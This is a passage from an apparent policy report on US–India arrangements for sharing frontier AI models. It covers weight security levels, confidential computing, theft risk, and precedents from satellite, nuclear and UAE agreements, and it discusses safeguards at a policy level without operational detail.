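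Inspectors could check the guards, the locks and the limit on outgoing data. A favorable report would show that a site was hard to steal from, but it would not rule out a theft.

### What a supplier can take back

The United States can cut off an Indian radio by withholding encryption keys, and a developer can cut off a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Both controls work because the user still needs something the supplier holds. After a cutoff, India would keep the messages it had already decoded and the answers it had already received from the model.

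A model whose weights are on an ordinary server can run without further help from the developer. If India kept a readable copy after a dispute with the United States, or a thief took one from India, Washington could demand it back, block chip sales or bring prosecutions, but none of these would stop the model from running.

Engineers are developing a technique called confidential computing that would make weights depend on a key, as a radio does. The weights stay encrypted except inside the chip that runs them, and the chip receives the key only after proving that it is running approved software. A developer in California could then make the weights in an Indian data centre unusable by withholding the key. RAND's specialists overwhelmingly saw this as the right next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in 2024.

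Confidential computing still falls short of level 5. Thiergart and colleagues note that chipmakers' security designs do not cover physical attacks on the chip, so whoever controlled the building might be able to get at the weights. In an Indian data centre, that would be an Indian company or the Indian government. Confidential computing would protect the weights much better against outside hackers than against a determined host.

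Any such switch would also put India at risk, because a developer that can withhold a key after a theft can also withhold it over a political dispute. The Indian delegation went to Washington in June 2026 to seek protection from this kind of cut-off. No design can both prevent the United States from switching off a model and ensure that India cannot keep it. The two governments could agree on when the supplier may use the switch, but that would be a political promise like the one Indian officials reported for COMCASA.

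### How quickly stolen weights lose their value

One objection is that theft matters less than it seems, because better models soon replace the stolen one. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million on the day of a theft would cost a paying customer about $277,000 six months later and $77,000 after a year.

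Other estimates vary but support the same conclusion. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices for a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year. It also cites earlier work in which the yearly fall ranged from about threefold on a difficult mathematics test to a thousandfold at some levels of performance. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer chip trail the frontier by a year or less. Anyone can lawfully download those models. The commercial value of stolen weights therefore probably falls quickly.

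But the September estimate measures the cost of matching a test score, and a thief may want a model that nobody would sell, such as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to a few trusted organisations. Even if a similar model were cheap a year later, someone who stole a model like that could attack hospitals or power grids within weeks, before their operators had repaired the software flaws it found.

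Even a short advantage may be valuable to a rival state. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a theft on the day of release could eliminate most of the lead. If the stolen model also helped the thief's researchers, they would keep some of the benefit after the model was out of date.

Falling costs are a better reason to limit how long weights are protected than to protect them less at the start. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, guarding the old weights at level 4 is expensive and achieves little. The United States would also risk much less by giving India those old weights than by giving it the weights of a new model.

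### Hosted access for an Indian agency

An Indian disaster agency might use an American model, hosted abroad, to find flooded villages in satellite images. If the images are Indian and unclassified, none of the defence agreements seems to apply. The agency has a contract with the supplier, and American export law determines whether the supplier may continue the service. CERT-In's access to American AI is more isolated, but the supplier can end that access too.

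The agreements begin to matter if the agency uploads American data. If BECA follows the Latvian terms, the agency might need written permission to process maps from the NGA (the American mapping agency) in an American company's cloud, because an outsider would control the facility. GSOMIA would presumably bar the agency from uploading a classified American image unless the US government had approved both the company and the purpose. COMCASA would matter only if the agency connected through American encryption equipment.

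Hosted access requires the least security from India, because the weights stay with the developer. India's main concern would be what its own questions revealed. Questions about flood pictures would reveal little, but a navy that kept asking about the noise of one type of submarine would reveal what it was hunting. GSOMIA would probably not protect a secret that an Indian officer typed into a commercial service, because India would not have given that secret to the US government.

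### Weights in a guarded Indian data centre

In this case, an American developer installs a frontier model near Hyderabad for several Indian ministries. A private Indian company runs the building and provides guards and vetted staff. The ministries' data stay in India, but the developer now has to defend a second site.

Storing the weights at more sites raises the risk of theft. If each site had an independent 5 per cent chance of theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 9.75 per cent with two sites and about 40 per cent with ten. The 5 per cent is invented, since nobody knows the real figure. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways developers can lose their weights, so weights that are well protected in California could still be stolen from a weak site in India.

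China and Pakistan would both have reason to try to steal the model, so level 4 looks like a sensible minimum. Level 5 would be very hard to combine with everyday use, because under the draft standard the ministries could not reach the model over the internet. Every office that used it would have to join the isolated network and meet the same strict building rules.

The developer would also have to consider the risk from the Indian state. RAND warns, without naming any countries, that weights are much harder to protect where intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home. Indian officials could reasonably raise the same concern about keeping their data on American servers.

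Commercial, unclassified weights fall outside GSOMIA and its annex, and almost certainly outside the other agreements too. COMCASA might cover American encryption devices that secure the connection, and BECA's rules might extend to a model trained on the NGA's maps, but neither agreement deals with weights in general. The 2009 monitoring clause would apply only if India bought the model from the US government as defence equipment. A secret provision could change this, but no official has described one. The developer would have to rely on its contract, the Indian courts and American export law.

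The US government could bring the weights under GSOMIA by classifying them. The annex would then offer a way to clear the company in Hyderabad, and India would have to report any loss. But the developer's engineers would need clearances to work with the weights, and the developer could no longer run the model in ordinary commercial data centres. Classification might suit a special version for the two militaries, but it would be a poor way to protect a product with millions of users.

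### A joint research team

Suppose researchers in Bengaluru and California are working together on a way to run a large model on cheaper chips. They share code and a list of failed experiments that could save a competitor months of work. If one of them joins a company in a third country, she can return her laptop and delete her files, but she will still remember which approach worked.

If a researcher leaves a commercial, unclassified project, none of the defence agreements restricts what she may tell her new employer. She may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and American export law may restrict some of the technology. If the two defence ministries had classified the work, GSOMIA would protect it even when people only talked about it, and the annex would extend that protection to private laboratories. Of the agreements, GSOMIA and its annex come closest to protecting ideas, because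 they control who may learn classified information.

Even then, a breach would be hard to prove. If her new employer's models suddenly became cheaper to run, she might have revealed the method, or the company might have discovered it independently. The published rules for maps and weapons include no test for determining which happened.

The team could probably work at RAND's level 2 or 3, with separate code repositories and access only for those who need it. At level 4, it would have to give up AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere and accept strict limits on travel. Level 5 would forbid remote work and the sharing of ideas outside approved rooms and networks, which would make it very difficult to run a team in two countries.

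The American researchers could instead keep the training method to themselves and let their colleagues in Bengaluru test the resulting model through hosted access. Less would then leak if someone left the Bengaluru team. But the Indian researchers would learn much less about how to build such a model, and that knowledge may be what India most wanted from the project.

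## Other agreements that could govern AI sharing with India

The defence agreements do not cover commercial model weights or unclassified research, but the United States has had to protect other civilian technology abroad. It lets India launch satellites with American parts, and it has agreed to supply fuel for Indian nuclear reactors. Since 2025 it has backed large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that use American chips. Private companies own much of the technology in these projects, as they do in AI.

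### American satellites on Indian rockets

US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and India's foreign minister, S. M. Krishna, signed a Technology Safeguards Agreement in New Delhi on 20 July 2009, SpaceNews reported. The same visit produced the understanding on end-use monitoring. A satellite may spend weeks at a launch site, where engineers could study its parts or copy its drawings. The agreement aims to prevent this while letting India launch the satellite. An official American summary, *Science Technology Health and Innovation*, says the agreement protects the technology and data of both countries.

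Britain concluded an agreement of the same kind in 2020, published as the UK government's *Agreement in the form of an Exchange of Notes* (2020). The safeguards in India probably work as that text describes, though India may have negotiated different terms.

Under the British terms, the American company writes a security plan in consultation with its British partner, and both governments approve it before any equipment arrives. The launch site has two kinds of guarded area. Only people authorised by the US government may enter a "segregated area", and Americans control access to it. Britain can admit its own authorised staff to a "controlled area", but authorised Americans may watch and inspect the American equipment there at all times. If Britain has concerns about one of the Americans controlling access, the two governments consult, but Britain has no veto. After a failed launch, any American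 debris that Britain recovers goes back to the United States or to another place both governments approve.

Confidential computing may not protect chips from whoever controls the building, and a segregated area would help with this weakness. If American staff controlled the server room in an Indian data centre, an Indian technician could not secretly open a server. India could still seize the room, but the Americans would know at once and might have time to erase the weights. Broken drives may still hold readable files, so the developer could treat them like rocket debris. These measures would cost more than guarding a satellite, because a model might need guards for years, whereas a satellite is launched within weeks.

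Signing a launch agreement does not guarantee a licence. In the British agreement, the United States says it intends to approve the necessary licences but keeps full authority to refuse them. India's agreement was narrow at first. In *Licensing Satellite Components for Launch from India* (2009), the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, the State Department office that licenses arms exports, explained that India could launch civil or non-commercial satellites with restricted American parts, but that the office would still normally refuse licences for commercial ones. Applicants had to state each satellite's purpose, orbit, coverage and buyer, and the United States could require monitoring. The Indian research institute IDSA noted that commercial launches would need a separate agreement.

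The narrow permission took effect quickly. Less than a month after the signing, SatNews' *O.K. Given By U.S. For ISRO To Launch Algerian Sats* (2009) reported that the United States had let India launch Algerian satellites with American components. In September 2015 the two governments extended the agreement by exchanging diplomatic notes, according to the catalogue record for the U.S. Department of State's *Nonproliferation* (2015). India launched 393 foreign satellites between 2015 and 2024, according to the German research institute SWP (2026), but that total is weak evidence of what the agreement achieved because it includes satellites without American parts.

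Guarded areas can also be politically unacceptable. Brazil signed a similar agreement in 2000, but its Senate refused to ratify it because it would have restricted Brazilian officials' access to American equipment at their own spaceport, as SpaceNews reported.

### What India accepted for nuclear fuel

India has accepted far more lasting conditions in its civil nuclear agreement with the United States. The two governments signed the agreement on 10 October 2008, two days after President Bush signed the law approving it, and it took effect that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The text, which the U.S. Department of State published in *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), includes rules on inspection, consent and termination.

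India agreed to keep American nuclear material and equipment under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards permanently. Its agreement with the IAEA took effect on 11 May 2009, according to the agency's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009). An earlier draft, *Official Text of India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Part II* (2008), let inspectors examine any item the agreement covered, but required them to keep inspections to the minimum needed and barred them from operating the facilities they inspected. India therefore opened civilian sites to an international body while keeping its weapons programme outside the arrangement. A similar arrangement for AI would lack an established inspectorate like the IAEA.

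The United States also controls what India does with used fuel. Reprocessing separates out plutonium and uranium, which can both go into new fuel, but the plutonium can also be used in a bomb. In the agreement, the United States consents to reprocessing in advance, but that consent took effect only once India had a new facility dedicated to reprocessing under safeguards and the two governments had agreed on procedures. The procedures, which the American non-proliferation group NTI reproduces in part, refer to two such facilities. According to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), they allow American visits of up to ten people and let the United States suspend its consent. If a suspension lasts more than six months, the two sides must discuss compensation.

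Fine-tuning (further training that changes how a model behaves) creates a similar problem for weights, because it can adapt a model to Indian medical records or remove its safeguards. An AI agreement could give India advance consent to fine-tune American weights in a dedicated facility under agreed procedures, so that India would not have to ask each time.

Products made from American material are harder to deal with. If an Indian-built reactor runs on fuel that is 30 per cent American, a minute attached to the nuclear agreement applies American rights over reprocessing and retransfer to 30 per cent of the plutonium it produces. If the reactor itself were American, those rights would presumably apply to all the plutonium.

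Neither rule suits AI. Nobody can separate out the 30 per cent of a model that came from American data. A rule based on equipment would be even worse for India, because it could bring any model trained on American chips under American control. A narrower rule would cover only models made by fine-tuning American weights or by training on an American model's answers.

The nuclear agreement also allows much more time than the Commerce Department did in June 2026, when it gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply with its order. If officials cannot process a licence application within two months, they must explain why on request. After a refusal or a four-month delay, the other government can demand consultations within 30 days. Either country must give a year's notice and its reasons before ending the agreement.

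The year's notice offers limited protection, because the country giving notice can stop cooperating sooner if it decides that consultations have failed. Chellaney (2007), in *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released*, complained that the United States could end cooperation at will. After cooperation stops, the United States may ask for its fuel and equipment back, but it must first consult India about keeping the reactors running, and it must pay fair market value for what it removes. A comparison chart from the Carnegie Endowment suggests that the United States can claim this right only during the notice year. A right of return would be of little use for model weights, since India could keep a copy. Notice and compensation would still help a hospital that had to move its systems to another model.

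### Data centres in the Emirates

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. It includes a planned 5-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt group that meets American security standards, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. The Emirati company G42 is to build the site and run it with several American companies, the department adds.

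The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that approved Emirati organisations must follow physical and computer security procedures, with regular audits, third-party checks and oversight from both governments. A separate 2024 agreement, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, is tied to Microsoft's $1.5 billion partnership with G42 and sets binding standards on security, export controls and data protection, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The agreement's name is slightly misleading, since the two companies announced it after consulting both governments.

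G42 is also testing a system that tracks every job on its AI chips and lets American partners check in real time who is using them. Jacob Helberg, the US official responsible for Pax Silica, said the system could give US policymakers "total transparency" and stressed that it was voluntary. The embassy has an interest in presenting the UAE as trustworthy, and its account includes no audit results.

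The first Nvidia chips had arrived in the UAE by May 2026. Two months later, the United States moved the UAE into A:5, a favoured group for exports, citing its status as a Major Defense Partner. India has had that status since 2016 and has been in A:5 since 2018, so neither explains why the UAE got its own AI arrangement. The UAE's willingness to accept monitoring and invest heavily in the United States probably mattered more. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes how the Biden administration had already used conditions in export licences to influence countries that wanted American computing power.

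Such tracking would help detect diversions like that of the servers shipped from Mumbai to Russia, because chips that disappeared from a monitored Indian data centre would stop reporting. It could also show Americans which Indian ministries were using the chips, and when. India might accept this for a commercial data centre but probably not for one used by its armed forces.

Monitoring also needs agreed consequences for violations. The New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* proposes two levels of response to chip diversions in the UAE, depending on how often they happen and when. A similar scale for India could keep the whole country from losing access because of one dishonest reseller. It would also let Washington respond to a minor breach without cutting off supply, which may be too drastic a step to use.

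### The ten-year defence framework

On 31 October 2025 in Kuala Lumpur, the US and Indian defence ministers, Pete Hegseth and Rajnath Singh, signed a ten-year defence framework that mentions AI. According to the US Department of War's fact sheet, the two countries will review export-control restrictions and plan to share information and facilities for testing defence equipment. The framework also calls for more exchange of data on objects in space and work on teams of humans and machines.

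The fact sheet does not state whether the framework is legally binding. It mostly describes intentions, with verbs such as "aim", "plan" and "envisions", whereas the nuclear agreement sets deadlines and duties. The framework is best read as a political commitment unless its full text contains firmer terms. Even a binding promise to review export controls would not be a promise to relax them, and the Commerce Department decides on most AI exports.

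Singh and Hegseth reviewed progress in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Rajnath Singh, US War Secretary Hegseth review progress of 10-year defence pact* (2026). Senior officers met under the framework in New Delhi on 17 and 18 November. INDIA New England News' *India, US Strengthen Military Cooperation With Focus on Cybersecurity and Advanced Technologies* (2026) lists their main subjects as specialised defence technologies, cybersecurity, training, combat medicine and logistics. AI could fall under specialised defence technologies, but is not listed by name.

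A US fact sheet on the partnership's first year, which Open Magazine covered in *India-US defence ties* (2026), focused on exercises, ship repairs and joint production. About 600 soldiers from each country trained together in September, partly with drones and autonomous systems. Some of the equipment may use AI, but none of this cooperation required the two countries to agree on how India would protect an American AI model.

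### Four ways to cover AI

The two governments could use GSOMIA and its annex, add an implementing arrangement to an existing agreement, negotiate a new agreement on AI, or rely on export licences and contracts. These options come from analysing the existing agreements, and neither government has announced them as a plan.

| Option | What it suits best | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
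| GSOMIA and the annex | Classified military models and research | A decision to classify, plus cleared companies and staff | Excludes ordinary commercial products |
| Implementing arrangement | One dataset or joint project | A deal between the agencies involved | Cannot go beyond the parent agreement |
| New AI agreement | Weights in India, assured supply | Negotiation, possibly approval by Congress | Slow and politically exposed |
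| Licences and contracts | Hosted access and chips | A company's application or an ordinary sale | Washington can change the rules alone |

Classified work is the easiest case. If the US and Indian navies wanted to train a model to detect submarines using secret sonar recordings, they could apply GSOMIA's rules to both the recordings and the model. They would still have to agree on who owned the model and whether India could keep using it after a dispute.

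An implementing arrangement would suit a defined exchange of data. BECA could probably support one for sharing labelled satellite images, with an annex listing the files and their permitted uses. Unclassified research would need a different parent agreement. A published arrangement between the two countries' nuclear regulators is a useful precedent. It provides for training and requires a separate agreement before either regulator temporarily assigns staff to the other. Joint AI research could work the same way, with general rules agreed once and each project or visiting researcher approved separately.

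A new agreement looks necessary if India wants more than a company's promise about weights stored in India. It could combine the guarded areas and security plans of the launch agreements with the nuclear agreement's rules on altered material and notice. But the British launch agreement leaves American licensing powers untouched, and an AI agreement with the same clause would not have prevented the June 2026 cut-off.

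The Commerce Department would therefore have to put any supply promise into its own regulations, perhaps as a general licence that covers many transfers to approved Indian sites. It would also have to limit its use of private letters against those sites. Bhandari (2023) suggested a pilot general licence for Indian space companies, and argued that export-control reform is more likely when it makes commercial sense. Reform may make commercial sense for AI too, because American AI companies want Indian customers. Approval by Congress would make a promise more durable, but it would take longer and give opponents another chance to block it.

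Licences and contracts already work. Most Indian users need only hosted access, and an agreement that made them follow the procedures for a missile sale would do more harm than good. A contract can provide for notice and compensation if the supplier withdraws, but it cannot stop the US government from ordering the supplier to withdraw. Broader agreements do not remove the need for licences. The Wire's *Indo-US Nuclear Cooperation Is Not Yet on the Fast Track* points out that India must still go through American arms-export licensing to obtain certain military technologies, despite the arrangements it has joined.

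### Who inspects, and where

American officials would have good reason to insist on inspections, because they could not otherwise check an Indian site's defences and Congress would probably not rely on trust. India has accepted outside checks before, at civilian nuclear sites and on its leaders' aircraft.

Indians could object that inspections give Americans a close look at sensitive facilities without proving that nobody has copied the model's weights. An AI inspection could be more intrusive than the weapons checks that caused controversy in 2009, because the servers that hold the weights might also hold questions that Indian ministries had asked the model.

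As a compromise modelled on the dedicated reprocessing facility, India could build a new data centre for American weights and keep its other work elsewhere, so inspectors would never need to enter an existing base. Auditors acceptable to both governments could check the site's defences without reading the ministries' questions. This would not satisfy anyone in Washington who wanted to search for hidden copies, but the United States might lose the whole agreement if it insisted on such a search.

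### India's ties with Russia

The UAE's ambassador has promised that his country is "not hedging" between the United States and other suppliers of AI. India is unlikely to promise anything similar. It buys Russian weapons, and some American officials would reasonably worry that a Russian adviser or a compromised Indian company could give Moscow access to American AI.

Washington has cooperated with India despite its ties to Russia when it wanted to. The US–India nuclear agreement names Russia among the friendly countries that might help restore India's fuel supply. In 2026, according to Open Magazine, American F-35 fighters took part in an exercise in India for the first time, although India operates the S-400, the Russian air defence system whose purchase by Turkey led Washington to remove Turkey from the F-35 programme. The visit suggests that the United States judges the Russian risk case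 by case. But flying a few aircraft at a chosen base is much less risky than leaving equipment in India permanently, so the visit does not show whether Washington would accept that risk for AI.

The British launch agreement is a model for writing such a judgement into a clause. It requires Britain to keep significant equipment, staff and money from countries outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group that restricts missile exports, out of its launch facilities. The regime includes Russia but not China, so an AI agreement would need its own list of excluded countries. It could bar Russian and Chinese staff, equipment and investment from the data centre without requiring India to stop buying Russian weapons. India would find this restriction much easier to accept than a general promise about its foreign policy.

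### Assured supply and reciprocity

India would push hardest for protection from another cut-off. The United States would answer that a supplier needs to act within minutes if someone steals a model or finds a way to use it to attack hospitals. Both concerns are legitimate, and the two governments could treat emergencies differently from political disputes. Washington might suspend access immediately for a short list of security reasons, with a time limit and a duty to explain, but give months of notice in every other case. The difficulty is that Washington would decide what counted as an emergency.

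India therefore also needs a fallback, as it did for nuclear fuel. The United States agreed to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to guard against disruption over the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies failed anyway, the two countries would bring together other suppliers. India could also take "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running, though the Carnegie Endowment (2008) noted that nobody had defined these measures.

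The AI equivalent of a fuel reserve could be an older, less valuable American model whose weights India may keep and run if the United States cuts off access. A hospital could then keep working with a weaker system. American developers might refuse to hand over even old weights. If they did, India could keep an open model ready instead. A tested fallback would protect patients better than a diplomatic assurance because it would work even if the United States broke its promise.

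India would also want the terms to apply both ways. The nuclear agreement uses reciprocal language, but in practice the United States mostly supplied and India mostly accepted conditions. An AI agreement could be more balanced, since India has engineers and data that American companies want. If India supplied crop surveys or medical scans, American companies could accept audits of how they used the data and a ban on training other models on it without consent. The companies might object to Indian inspectors in California for the same reasons India objects to American inspectors in Hyderabad, so an independent auditor would be easier for both to accept.

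The UAE has paid for its partnership partly with money, and puts its total commitment at $1.4 trillion. India cannot easily match that, so American negotiators may feel less pressure to give it special terms. India's better argument is that American AI companies already depend on its large market and many engineers.

### Negotiating time and the pace of AI

The nuclear agreement took almost three and a half years from the joint statement of July 2005 to its entry into force, and some of the defence agreements took more than a decade. If AI costs kept falling 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated, work costing $1 million when negotiations began would cost about $126 three and a half years later. An agreement designed only for the models that existed when negotiations began would therefore protect files that almost nobody still wanted to steal.

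That is a good reason to leave particular models out of the main text. The two governments could put them in an annex that officials update every few months, much as the Latvian mapping agreement lists individual map series. They could also start with a small exchange, as they did with non-commercial satellites, and extend the agreement by diplomatic notes if that worked.

A quickly negotiated agreement could expose Indian ministers to the old accusation that they had accepted American terms without proper debate, and hurried officials might approve a site with weak security. Frequent updates would also make India's access less certain if Washington could remove a model from the annex at will. The parts of the agreement should therefore last for different periods. Technical standards might need revision every six months, but a hospital planning its computer systems needs a supply promise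 lasting several years. The duties to protect weights and data should continue after the agreement ends, as the nuclear safeguards do, for as long as the files remain sensitive.
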